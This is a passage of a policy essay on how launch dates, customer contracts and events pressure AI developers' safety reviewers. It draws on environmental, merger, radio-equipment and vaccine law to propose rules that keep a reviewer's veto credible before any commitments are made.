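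After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, some experts called for outside checks on such decisions. Fazl Barez, who leads the AI governance initiative at Oxford's Martin School, welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop, but said there had to be a way to find out how companies made these decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he argued that they should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

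Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's in London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had stopped a very dangerous model or one that was only slightly worse than its predecessor. They also could not tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if it had promised the model to customers for the next day.

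## Laws that forbid or limit commitment before review

The companies that stopped AI releases had chosen their own commitments, so their decisions are weak evidence of what they would have done after promising more. In some other fields, the law limits what a company or public agency may commit to while a review is pending. Legislators and courts have had to define "commitment" to enforce these limits, and their definitions differ widely.

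### Studying a project before agreeing to it

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. An agency often begins with an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, it must write a full environmental impact statement. It may still approve a harmful project, because the act governs only how agencies decide. A study finished after the decision can therefore do little to change it, and courts have held that agencies must complete the study before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources".

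In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), Trott and Kleinfeld, two of the three federal appeals judges on the case, disagreed about what that phrase covers. The dispute was over whaling by the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state. The Makah had hunted whales for 1,500 years but stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had almost wiped out the grey whale. When the whales recovered, the tribe asked the government to help it get a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

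In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose a quota, once the tribe had documented its need, and to help manage the hunt. It made the proposal that June but withdrew it because too few countries supported it. Nobody had yet assessed the environmental effects. In July 1997, after opponents complained, NOAA promised an assessment, and it published a draft 28 days later. On 13 October, it signed a second agreement with the tribe. Four days later, just in time for the commission's next meeting, it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact.

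Trott, writing for the majority, dated NOAA's commitment to March 1996. From then on, NOAA risked breaking a contract if it withdrew its support for environmental reasons. In its assessment, NOAA wrote that appearing to withdraw would "likely plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States". NOAA had created this drawback itself by making the commitment, and then included it in the study meant to inform its decision.

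The court ordered the government to set aside its finding, suspend the agreement and assess the hunt again. It doubted that officials who had already promised their support would be objective the second time, so it required them to prove their objectivity if the new assessment came back to court.

Kleinfeld dissented because the agreement didn't allow anyone to kill a whale. The commission still had to grant a quota, which had looked unlikely, and further regulation had to follow. He thought an assessment was early enough if it came before whaling began, and that requiring one sooner was like booking the hall and paying the band before a couple got engaged. The majority had also found no error in the assessment. Kleinfeld warned that if judges punished officials for showing a preference, officials would hide the signs of it in "the land of winks and nods".

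Kleinfeld found it hard to imagine the tribe winning damages, so refusal would probably have done more political than financial harm. The majority thought it "highly likely" that the commitment had slanted the assessment, but could not show what an earlier assessment would have found. Later events don't settle this. A second assessment in 2001 again found no significant impact, which could reflect either an honest judgement or a lasting preference. The same appeals court then required a full impact statement.

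The sanction also came late. Makah hunters had killed a whale in May 1999, a year before the ruling.

### When a condition is not enough

Trott noted that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment. The city of West Hollywood had included such a condition in an agreement with developers, and in *Save Tara v. City of West Hollywood* (2008), the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether the condition was enough to let the city sign the agreement before the environmental review.

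The city owned a 1923 house, nicknamed Tara, where two non-profit developers wanted to build about 35 flats for older people on low incomes. In May 2004, the city council approved an agreement to transfer the land and lend the developers $1 million. The transfer and about half the loan depended on complying with California's environmental review law. The city had not yet prepared the report this law required.

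The court rejected two simple rules. The city argued that only an unconditional agreement counted as approval. That rule would have let an agency settle almost everything before its review. A lower court had required a report before any agreement on a project defined well enough to study. Under that rule, a city might have had to pay for a long study before it could give a developer even preliminary help.

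The court asked whether the agency had committed itself "as a practical matter" in a way that effectively ruled out alternatives, including not building at all. It treated a written condition as "relevant but not determinative".

West Hollywood failed this test partly because it had promised to lend about $475,000 before the review was complete, with repayment coming from the project's income over as long as 55 years. Once the money was lent, the city could recover it if it approved the project but would lose it if it rejected the project, so the loan was part of the cost of a veto rather than a sunk cost.

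City officials had also told residents that a $4.2 million federal grant obliged the city to continue. The housing manager told the council that its vote would "commit the city as long as the developer delivers". Under the agreement, tenants would move out before the final decision, a step the court considered likely to be irreversible. After residents sued, the city rewrote the agreement to keep complete discretion over the environmental review, but the court still found that the city had committed itself.

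The court accepted that officials can favour a project before its review. Enthusiastic statements alone would rarely count as approval, but in this case they came with money, a detailed agreement and plans to move the tenants.

As in *Metcalf*, the court canceled the approvals and made the city decide again, this time with an environmental report. The city had already completed a report in 2006, and the ruling left it free to approve the project a second time.

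The test's main weakness is that a city can't easily tell in advance how many loans and announcements amount to a commitment. Leslie Walker predicted on a land-use law blog that the decision would impede agreements on redevelopment, affordable housing and infrastructure. That is a serious drawback when the project is housing for poor people. But a test based only on the contract would have missed most of what tied West Hollywood to the project, because the rewritten condition let the city refuse.

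### Weaker federal rules since 2025

In *Metcalf*, Trott relied partly on regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, which required agencies to begin environmental review "at the earliest possible time". The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. The act still contains the phrase about irreversible commitments, but it lists them as something an impact statement must describe, and it was courts that turned the phrase into a deadline. Opponents of a project can still cite those rulings, but no timing rule now covers the whole federal government.

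In May 2025, the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental studies. It also said that judges need not cancel an approval because of a flawed study unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a better study.

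The Supreme Court did not overrule *Metcalf*, because it was considering a study's content rather than its timing. But its remarks move closer to Kleinfeld's view of the remedy. They could also help agencies that commit earliest, because the more firmly an agency has committed to a project, the harder it is to show that it might have rejected it.

*Save Tara* is based on state law, so neither federal change affects it directly. California narrowed that law in 2025 by exempting much new housing in built-up areas from review.

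### Signing a merger but waiting to carry it out

Under European merger law, companies planning a large merger may sign and announce an agreement, but they must notify the European Commission and wait for approval before carrying it out. The rule exists partly because merged companies are difficult to separate. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for starting early, which lawyers call "gun-jumping".

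In December 2014, the telecommunications group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal. The European Commission approved the purchase in April 2015, and Altice took ownership of the shares only after that. But the contract gave Altice power over PT Portugal's business from the day of signing. PT Portugal needed Altice's consent to change its prices or enter into any material contract, however small, according to IEU Monitoring's *Altice Europe v Commission* (2021). Altice also had a say in hiring and dismissing senior managers, and could claim compensation if PT Portugal ignored these terms.

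The courts rejected Altice's argument that it could not have carried out the merger before it owned the shares. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) explains that the law forbids a buyer to acquire even the possibility of decisive influence before approval. The contract terms were therefore enough for a breach, whether or not Altice used them.

Altice did use them, giving instructions on how to negotiate certain contracts and becoming involved in a promotional campaign. It also received detailed commercial information without the usual safeguards. Collins (2023) noted in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*, an advisory opinion for the court, that Altice had ignored explicit advice that its conduct could amount to gun-jumping.

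A buyer needs some protection while it waits, or the seller could run the business down. European law allows terms that are necessary to preserve the company's value, but Altice had not shown that its broad veto rights were necessary. It can be hard to tell which vetoes are. A buyer might reasonably want to block the sale of a factory but not a routine order for office supplies, and many contracts fall between the two.

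The Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018. Two appeals reduced the fine to about €115.2 million, or 2% of the €5.789 billion Altice paid for PT Portugal, according to The Portugal News. Competition Policy International's *EU Commission Fines Altice $153 Million for Closing PT Portugal Deal Early* reported that the fine did not affect the Commission's approval of the deal. The last appeal ended in November 2023, almost nine years after Altice signed the contract.

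A company may close a deal before regulators approve it if its contract makes waiting look more expensive than a fine. The European Commission accused the gene-sequencing company Illumina of this in 2023, when it fined Illumina €432 million for buying the cancer-test maker GRAIL before approval. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the break-up fee it would owe if the purchase failed. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, and the Commission withdrew the fine.

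The European Commission is still enforcing its rule against completing mergers before approval. Euronext's *Vivendi hit additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026) reports that the Commission accuses the media group Vivendi of taking over the publisher Lagardère before the deal was approved. Vivendi had not yet answered the latest charges in early September 2026, according to MLex's *Vivendi to answer latest EU gun-jumping chargesheet 'in coming weeks'* (2026).

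The waiting rule does not limit break-up fees. In December 2023, the software company Adobe abandoned its purchase of the design company Figma because it saw no clear path to approval in Europe and Britain, and it paid Figma a $1 billion break-up fee. The fee made refusal expensive for Adobe, which had agreed to pay it, but not for the regulators.

### Selling a device but waiting to deliver it

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires authorisation for many phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves, because faulty ones can interfere with other equipment. Manufacturers could previously sign conditional sales contracts for unauthorised devices only with wholesalers or retailers. In June 2021, the FCC's *Allowing Earlier Equipment Marketing and Importation Opportunities* (2021) allowed them to sign these contracts with the public too.

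A company may now advertise a device and take orders from consumers before authorisation, but it may not deliver the device until it is authorised. *New FCC Equipment Marketing Rules Allow Pre-Sale of Radio Frequency Devices* explains that the seller must tell buyers about this condition when marketing the product. The seller must also tell them what it will owe them if authorisation fails, according to TLP's *FCC Releases R&O Modifying RF Equipment Import and Sale Rules* (2021).

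The FCC wanted its rules to accommodate pre-launch orders and crowdfunding, and electronics companies had asked for more freedom to prepare for launches. The new rules let them import up to 12,000 devices for certain pre-sale activities, according to Next TV's *FCC Loosens Rules on Device Importation, Marketing, Pre-Sales*. A manufacturer that does this must have a process for retrieving the devices if authorisation fails, and must keep records for at least five years of who received them.

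Delivery is a much clearer test than practical commitment or decisive influence, because a seller knows whether it has shipped a product and an inspector can check. Breaking the FCC's marketing rules can be expensive. In 2020, the agency fined the hobby retailer HobbyKing almost $2.9 million for marketing drone transmitters that did not comply.

The rule protects the airwaves better than it protects customers' money. Suppose 100,000 people each pay a $50 deposit, and the seller spends the $5 million on factory equipment. If the device fails its tests, the seller may owe refunds that it can't pay. Refusing approval would also disappoint 100,000 people instead of a few shops. That is less likely to influence a reviewer of radio equipment, where the tests largely compare measurements with published limits, than a reviewer who has to judge an uncertain risk.

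### Paying only for an authorised vaccine

In July 2020, the US government ordered 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech were still testing. It agreed to pay $1.95 billion on delivery, but only if the FDA had authorised or approved the vaccine. Lawyers call this kind of term a condition precedent, meaning that an obligation arises only once a stated event has occurred.

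Pfizer began production before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company was putting about $2 billion at risk. If the FDA had refused authorisation, the government would have owed nothing for the doses and Pfizer would have owed no penalty for failing to supply them. Pfizer would have lost what it had spent on production, without any law or fine imposing that loss.

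Only a company with enough money can accept such terms. The government also promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and $1.6 billion to Novavax to help pay for development and production before authorisation. The FDA authorised Novavax's vaccine only in July 2022 and never authorised AstraZeneca's. The public took on much of the risk, which was reasonable during a pandemic, when waiting to build factories could have led to many deaths.

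A supplier that bears the loss also has a stronger reason to want approval and to present its results favourably. The FDA could guard against this because its reviewers analyse detailed trial data themselves. A reviewer who sees only the supplier's summary would have less protection.

### Who pays for a refusal

| Rule | Allowed before review | Not allowed before review | Who loses if the reviewer refuses |
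|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Studies and preliminary support | Commitments that rule out alternatives | The agency and its partners |
| EU merger control | Signing and announcing | Gaining control of the other company | The buyer and seller, as their contract divides it |
| Radio equipment | Advertising and conditional sales | Delivery to consumers | The seller, or buyers whom it can't refund |
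| Pfizer's vaccine order | Production at Pfizer's expense | Payment for the doses | Pfizer |

A complete ban on early commitments would remove the $80 million from the worked example and lower the break-even probability from 6% back to 2%. But the developer would lose any benefit of preparing customers early, and someone would have to decide which preparations counted as commitments.

A broad definition of commitment, like the one in *Save Tara*, covers more of the pressure on a reviewer but leaves people unsure what they may do. The FCC's delivery rule is easy to follow, but it permits almost every kind of pressure short of delivery.

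Conditions preserve more of the benefits. In the worked example, though, making the customers' credits depend on clearance lowered the break-even probability only to 3.5%, because the contracts did not cover the developer's other losses.

Moving the loss to whoever committed early may not reduce the total, but a reviewer who doesn't bear the loss has less reason to count it. Pfizer's $2 billion, for example, was not the FDA's money. An AI company's internal review body is in a weaker position, because the company that made the commitments also employs the reviewers. If the company had to pay, their break-even probability would stay at 6% unless they were instructed to ignore its losses.

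Shifting the loss to the supplier can also discourage careless commitments, since a supplier with its own money at risk has to consider the chance of refusal before it starts. However, a supplier that expects the reviewer to give in will put that chance near zero, so the threat of a loss will hardly affect its plans.

### What a conditional contract leaves in place

A condition in an agreement can release a party from what it owes, but people may still have made plans around the expected result. After a merger is announced, some employees of the company being sold may look for other jobs, even though regulators could still block the deal. In West Hollywood, the mayor had publicly called the housing project "a win-win-win" before the environmental review. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that an agency that had publicly defended a project and spent heavily on it "will not be easily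 deterred from taking whatever steps remain".

California courts had earlier called this "bureaucratic and financial momentum". Officials who have spent months on one plan know it better than the alternatives, and changing course means admitting that some of their work was wasted. A contract can state that the agency remains free to refuse, but that doesn't make it easier for officials to change course.

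Pfizer's order did not change political expectations either. President Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November 2020. In guidance published in October despite White House objections, the FDA asked for a median of at least two months of safety data after vaccination was complete. This made authorisation before the election very unlikely, and Pfizer applied for it on 20 November.

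The *Washington Post* reported that on 11 December the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. Its outside advisers had voted 17 to 4 in favour the day before, so any pressure probably affected the hour of the decision more than its outcome.

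## Designing a veto that comes before the commitments

Pfizer's conditional contract did not protect the FDA from political pressure, and conditional contracts alone would not leave an AI developer's reviewers free to refuse a launch. The developer also needs rules for announcements, events, advertising and testing time.

### What developers' own rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires testing before deployment, and adequate safeguards if the model is dangerous enough. It has no rule against announcing a date, signing customers or buying advertising first, and no rule guaranteeing testers a minimum amount of time. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't include either rule. The company could announce a launch on the day testing begins and still comply with both documents, as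 long as the review ends before the release.

Outside testing is also negotiable. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, its 2025 framework commits it to working with third parties "when available and feasible". If a laboratory study takes six weeks and the launch is three weeks away, the company can call the study infeasible and skip it without anyone having judged it unnecessary.

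In one case, a planned launch excuses a review. Under the May document, OpenAI checks every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids paperwork on a model that customers are about to stop using. But if the new launch is delayed, customers will keep using the old model while its report goes out of date. Ending the exemption after a month would fix this.

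Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works largely through Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers a review process before internal deployment, when customers are less likely to be waiting for the model.

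In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests that a developer could write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Reviewers could then set their own schedule, but they might miss a fault that appears in only one version, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Vague rules seem to be common across companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

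Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and some of the documents have since changed. But they found that a company that copied the best governance rule from each of its peers would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Other AI companies have therefore already accepted many of the missing rules.

### Making a timing rule binding

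Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. If a company wrote "no public date before clearance" into its framework, the state could probably hold it to that rule. Legislators would not have to define a commitment, because the company would already have defined it.

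A $1 million fine would be a modest threat next to the $80 million of commitments in the worked example. A developer that expects early announcements to bring in more than the fine might just pay it. Companies may also avoid writing a strict rule if only those that write one can be fined for breaking it.

A developer can also change its framework. Nolan reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish material changes to its May document, so it could in principle drop a timing rule, announce a launch and publish the change afterwards. To prevent this, a developer could state that no change applies to a model that has already reached the testers.

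One company's rule can also spread to others. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If several developers adopted a timing rule and found it workable, legislators could more easily require it of the rest.

### Clearance before any public date

The central rule is that nobody outside the company hears a launch date until the review body has cleared the version to be released. Engineers and support staff can still work towards an internal target date, which is easy to change.

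OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6 Astra. Two days before the release, it declared the safeguards sufficient but still declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It did this for one unusually dangerous model and has not made it a rule in either framework.

Waiting costs money because customers can't prepare for a date they don't know. In the worked example, each week without the model costs $10 million in lost sales. If customers need two weeks' notice after clearance, the rule costs $20 million on every launch, including the safe ones. Committing early cost $10 million on average when there was a one-in-four chance of a 4% test result. With those figures, a one-week gap breaks even and a two-week gap costs more than it saves.

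The rule is therefore most valuable when the gap is short. A model that runs on the developer's own servers needs no shipping, and customers with conditional contracts can do much of their preparation before clearance. In the worked example, the two days OpenAI took with Astra would cost about $3 million.

Executives can get around the rule by hinting at a date. If an executive posts that next week will be exciting and nothing appears, the audience will be disappointed nearly as much as a missed launch date would disappoint them. The rule should cover such hints, though it will never prevent all of them.

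Leaks are harder to control. A newspaper may report the internal target date, and people will then expect the model whatever the company does. But a leak creates no contracts, venue bookings or refund obligations, and if the company refuses to confirm the date, it has less to retract. A veto after a leak would therefore do some damage to the company's reputation but little of the other harm that comes from breaking commitments, unless an executive leaked the date on purpose.

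### A list of commitments and a spending limit

Staff can follow a rule about commitments only if they know what counts as one. A workable list would include:

- telling outsiders a date, a month or a season for the launch
- inviting people to an event about the model
- signing a contract that makes the developer pay for a delay
- letting an early-access customer or cloud platform announce the model
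- advertising features that only the new model has.

Anything else that would cost money to cancel would count towards a spending limit, which should apply to the cancellation cost rather than the price. A $5 million hall that is free to cancel until the week before the launch adds nothing to the cost of a veto until then. A $200,000 advertisement can add much more than its price if buyers later claim refunds.

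The limit also has to apply to the running total. If staff could separately approve any commitment under $1 million, 20 commitments of $900,000 each would add $18 million. In the worked example, a total limit of $2 million would keep the rise in the break-even probability to a tenth of a percentage point.

Someone has to keep the total up to date, because some commitments, such as early access, grow over time. OpenAI already promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Adding a dated list of commitments to those records would let an investigator see what the company had promised by the time the reviewers decided.

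Some exceptions will be justified, such as a venue that has to be booked a year ahead. The chief financial officer could approve these and send the reviewers a copy. If the reviewers approved them instead, they would become partly responsible for the launch plan and might find it harder to disrupt later.

No list will be complete, and people under pressure to sell will find acts that aren't on it. The developer could add a general ban on anything that makes refusal harder in practice, like the test in *Save Tara*, but staff would then struggle, as Californian cities do, to know what they may do. It is probably better to start with a short list and a spending limit, and to add items when someone finds a gap. This part is only a proposal, and OpenAI's two frameworks contain nothing like it.

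### Contracts that allow for a safety delay

Customers may need to sign before clearance, if only to reserve capacity. Their contracts can make delivery depend on clearance and exclude penalties for a safety delay. A short clause could read:

> *Clearance.* The Developer will supply the New Model only after its Review Body has cleared in writing the version to be supplied. Any date given before then is an estimate. *Safety delay.* If the Review Body refuses or postpones clearance, the Developer will tell the Customer within two working days. The Developer will owe no credit, penalty or damages for the delay. It will keep supplying the Current Model on existing terms and will refund any advance payment for the New Model on request. *Exit.* If the Review Body has not cleared the New Model within 90 days of the estimated date, the Customer may cancel its order without charge. *Other delays.*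 The Developer may not rely on this clause for a delay with any other cause.

Lawyers would have to adapt this to local law and the deal. The promise to keep supplying the current model matters most to the customer, who would otherwise carry the whole risk of a refusal. The right to cancel makes a long delay more expensive, but only after 90 days, so it doesn't discourage the reviewers from asking for one more week.

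The last sentence guards against abuse, since a developer whose engineers are running late would save money by calling the delay a safety matter. Requiring a written decision from the review body makes that harder, although an executive could still ask the reviewers for a delay that safety doesn't require. A customer who suspects this could ask an independent auditor to read the decision confidentially.

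Large customers may refuse the clause or want something in return. A lower price is a better concession than a penalty for delay. Suppose the customers in the worked example accept the risk of delay in exchange for $5 million off the total price. The discount is the same whether the model arrives on time or a month late, so it gives nobody a reason to hurry the reviewers. Boeing could have offered Southwest a lower price instead of a rebate that depended on the training decision, though Southwest would then have had less protection against an aircraft that was hard to learn to fly.

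Vaccine orders and radio equipment sales have included similar conditions, but no public AI example is known, so this clause, too, is only a proposal for AI.

### A review window that can restart

The review window should have a minimum length. Three weeks might give testers two weeks to run their tests and reviewers one week to read the results and decide. If training runs late, the launch date should move so that the testers keep their full two weeks.

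A minimum testing period is of little use if engineers can replace the model on the last day. OpenAI's rules partly address this. Its 2025 framework covers significant changes to how people can use a model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer apply. Under the May document, OpenAI updates its safety report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities. Neither document gives testers a fixed number of days after a change.

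Restarting the whole window for every change would be wasteful. If the window is three weeks and engineers adjust the model every week, they will never release it. The amount of repeated work could instead depend on what changed.

| Change after delivery | What the testers repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training to improve the model | The whole review |
| Wider access, such as published weights or new tools | The whole review of what the new access allows |
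| New instructions or filters | Automated tests and a two-day check by people |
| A repair the reviewers asked for | Automated tests and a search for side effects |

Even a small update can do damage. xAI blamed one for Grok's antisemitic posts, and a two-day check might have caught the fault.

Repairs need lighter treatment because if fixing a fault always added three weeks, engineers would have a reason to argue that the fault was minor. But lighter treatment also gives them a reason to describe other changes as repairs, so the reviewers should decide which row applies.

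A clearance should specify which version it covers and when it stops being valid. OpenAI already records why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs between clearance and launch, the clearance should lapse until the reviewers have reassessed the model.

### Events that don't need the model

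Developers book large events months before reviewers can decide on a new model. They can keep the event from depending on that decision by planning a programme of only products the reviewers have already cleared, then adding the new model if it is ready.

OpenAI had a fallback plan for GPT-4o, but a reviewer might still have hesitated to replace the model at an event planned around it. Organisers should therefore write a programme that doesn't include the model before they send invitations, and avoid hinting at a surprise. If people wouldn't attend without the model, the event is a product launch, and the organisers should wait for clearance before inviting anyone.

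A programme with several unrelated products is safer than one with a single replacement, which might share the new model's fault.

### Stopping criteria written before dates

Reviewers who choose their standard after seeing the launch plan may choose one that the model can meet. If they write down beforehand which results would stop a release, anyone who wants to relax the standard has to say so openly.

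Standard risk management also sets its criteria first. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. AI developers are usually less precise. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

OpenAI has tried part of this by setting warning levels for its automated tests in advance. But crossing one doesn't automatically stop a release, because the Safety Advisory Group then makes an overall judgement. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project argued that even if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

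Anthropic has moved away from detailed criteria. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it now asks for a strong overall argument that a model is safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led this change welcomed the end of some "old requirements that I felt were distorting our safety efforts". This is a serious objection to detailed criteria, because a team that must pass a test written two years ago may spend months on it instead of studying a more important danger.

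Writing the criteria for each model shortly before its testing starts would reduce this problem, because the criteria would be months old at most. Reviewers could also depart from a criterion if the test turned out to be faulty, provided they gave their reasons in writing. Meeting every criterion should not guarantee clearance, since testers may find a danger that nobody had thought to list.

The break-even probability may be the most useful number to fix early. If the review body in the worked example records its 2% limit before the developer commits to anything, and keeps to it, later commitments can't raise the limit to 6%. But reviewers can rarely estimate a risk that precisely, so someone who wants to approve the model can lower the estimate instead of raising the limit.

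### No decision means no release

If the reviewers have not decided by the launch date, OpenAI's leadership can release the model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. A safer default is to hold the model until someone with the power to clear it has done so in writing.

OpenAI uses a similar default during training and internal use. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably broken a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

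The same August document shows that OpenAI can delay work until a condition is met. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence about its safeguards, and restarted the run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI acknowledged that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But outsiders hadn't been given a date for a training run, so these examples don't prove that the company would do the same with an announced launch.

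The danger is that reviewers could block a model by doing nothing, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents. To prevent this without releasing the model, the board's safety committee could take over any decision the review body hasn't made within five working days of its deadline. The model would stay on hold until the committee decides. Deputies should replace members who are ill or on holiday.

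Executives can still put pressure on the people who have to sign. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, serve one-year terms, so the group may have different members the year after it delays a popular model. A company could at least promise not to change the membership during a review. If the chief executive can override a refusal, the board should receive the override and the reasons for it in writing before the launch.

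### The worked example again

Under the original commitments, the reviewer who put the risk at 4% approved the model. Adding the clause on safety delays to the contracts removes the $50 million in credits, which lowers *C* to $30 million and the break-even probability to 3.5%. Stopping the release then costs $70 million and prevents $80 million in expected harm, so the same reviewer vetoes it.

The reviewer can do better than stopping the release by requiring another week of testing. The extra week costs $10 million in lost sales and $30 million in other losses, but it prevents an expected $60 million of harm. The net gain is $20 million, compared with $10 million from stopping the release. With conditional contracts, the extra week is the best choice whenever the risk is between about 2.7% and 6%, whereas it was never the best choice with all the commitments in place.

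The developer can reduce *C* further by buying advertising only after clearance and planning an event that works without the model. The table assumes that planning the event this way cuts the event and reputation losses from $20 million to $5 million. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Arrangement | *C* | Break-even probability | Cost of one more week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original commitments | $80 million | 6% | $90 million |
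| Credits depend on clearance | $30 million | 3.5% | $40 million |
| Advertising bought after clearance | $20 million | 3% | $30 million |
| Event works without the model | $5 million | 2.25% | $15 million |
| No commitments | $0 | 2% | $10 million |

The contract clause makes the largest difference because the credits were the largest commitment. A developer with few contracts and a large event would gain more by changing the event.

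These figures leave out what customers lose when they give up their credits. If customers are unprepared, the delay may still cost them $50 million, and the clause has only moved the loss from the developer to them. The clause reduces the total loss only if customers respond by keeping their old software running. At a 4% risk, the extra week remains worthwhile only if it costs customers less than $20 million. Limiting their losses is another reason to include the promise to keep supplying the current model.

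The design also doesn't make a developer care about harm to other people. For a developer that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the break-even probability falls from 24% with all its commitments to 9% with *C* at $5 million, and is still 8% with no commitments. Its reviewers would still approve a model with a 4% risk unless told to count everyone's losses.

### What customers and rivals would do

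Customers can fairly complain that this design makes it hard to plan. A hospital that wants to replace its software, for example, needs to know when to book staff. Instead of a launch date, the developer can offer a minimum notice period, such as a promise to keep the old model available for three months after the new one arrives. Customers can then choose when to switch, and most no longer need to know the launch date.

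A developer can also be open about a model it has not cleared. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its chief executive published an essay explaining that safety measures had to keep up with development. Such an explanation lets customers know that they should keep their current systems.

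Rivals may gain more from the silence. A customer might sign a three-year contract with a competitor in April because they haven't heard that a better model is coming in May. Announcing that a model is in testing, without giving a date, keeps some of these customers but will lose others to a rival that gives one.

The design doesn't remove the pressure of a rival's launch, but it greatly reduces the added pressure from commitments. In the earlier example, reducing *C* to $5 million lowers the break-even probability just before the rival's launch from 7% to 3.25%, so a reviewer who puts the risk at 4% would still refuse.

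### Unfinished models and cautious reviewers

An early review may examine a model that engineers are still changing, so its results may not apply to the version customers get. But waiting for the final version leaves little time to build safeguards. Developers can therefore do two reviews. The first looks for dangers that will need months of work, and only the second can lead to clearance. OpenAI does something similar when it starts building safeguards for a model that seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

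People may treat the early review as a promise. If testers find nothing alarming in March, the sales team may start signing customers for May as though the reviewers had already agreed. The early report should list the questions that remain open, and the rule on public dates should stay in force until the second review ends.

If stopping a release costs less, reviewers will also do it more often, and some of those refusals will be wrong. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at 1%. With no commitments, stopping the release costs $40 million and prevents only $20 million in expected harm. The reviewer may stop it anyway if they expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for a lost product.

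This reviewer would do better to ask for one extra week, which costs $10 million and prevents an expected $15 million of harm. A second is not justified, because only $5 million of expected harm remains after the first. Even if the second week prevented three quarters of that, it would avert less than $4 million of harm and cost another $10 million.

To discourage needless delays, the review body could record what it expects each extra week of testing to find and later compare this with the results. This would help identify reviewers who repeatedly ask for more time and never learn anything, as well as those who never ask for more time, even on models that later prove to have serious faults. A refusal could also be appealed to the board's safety committee, provided that the developer makes no commitments while the appeal is pending.
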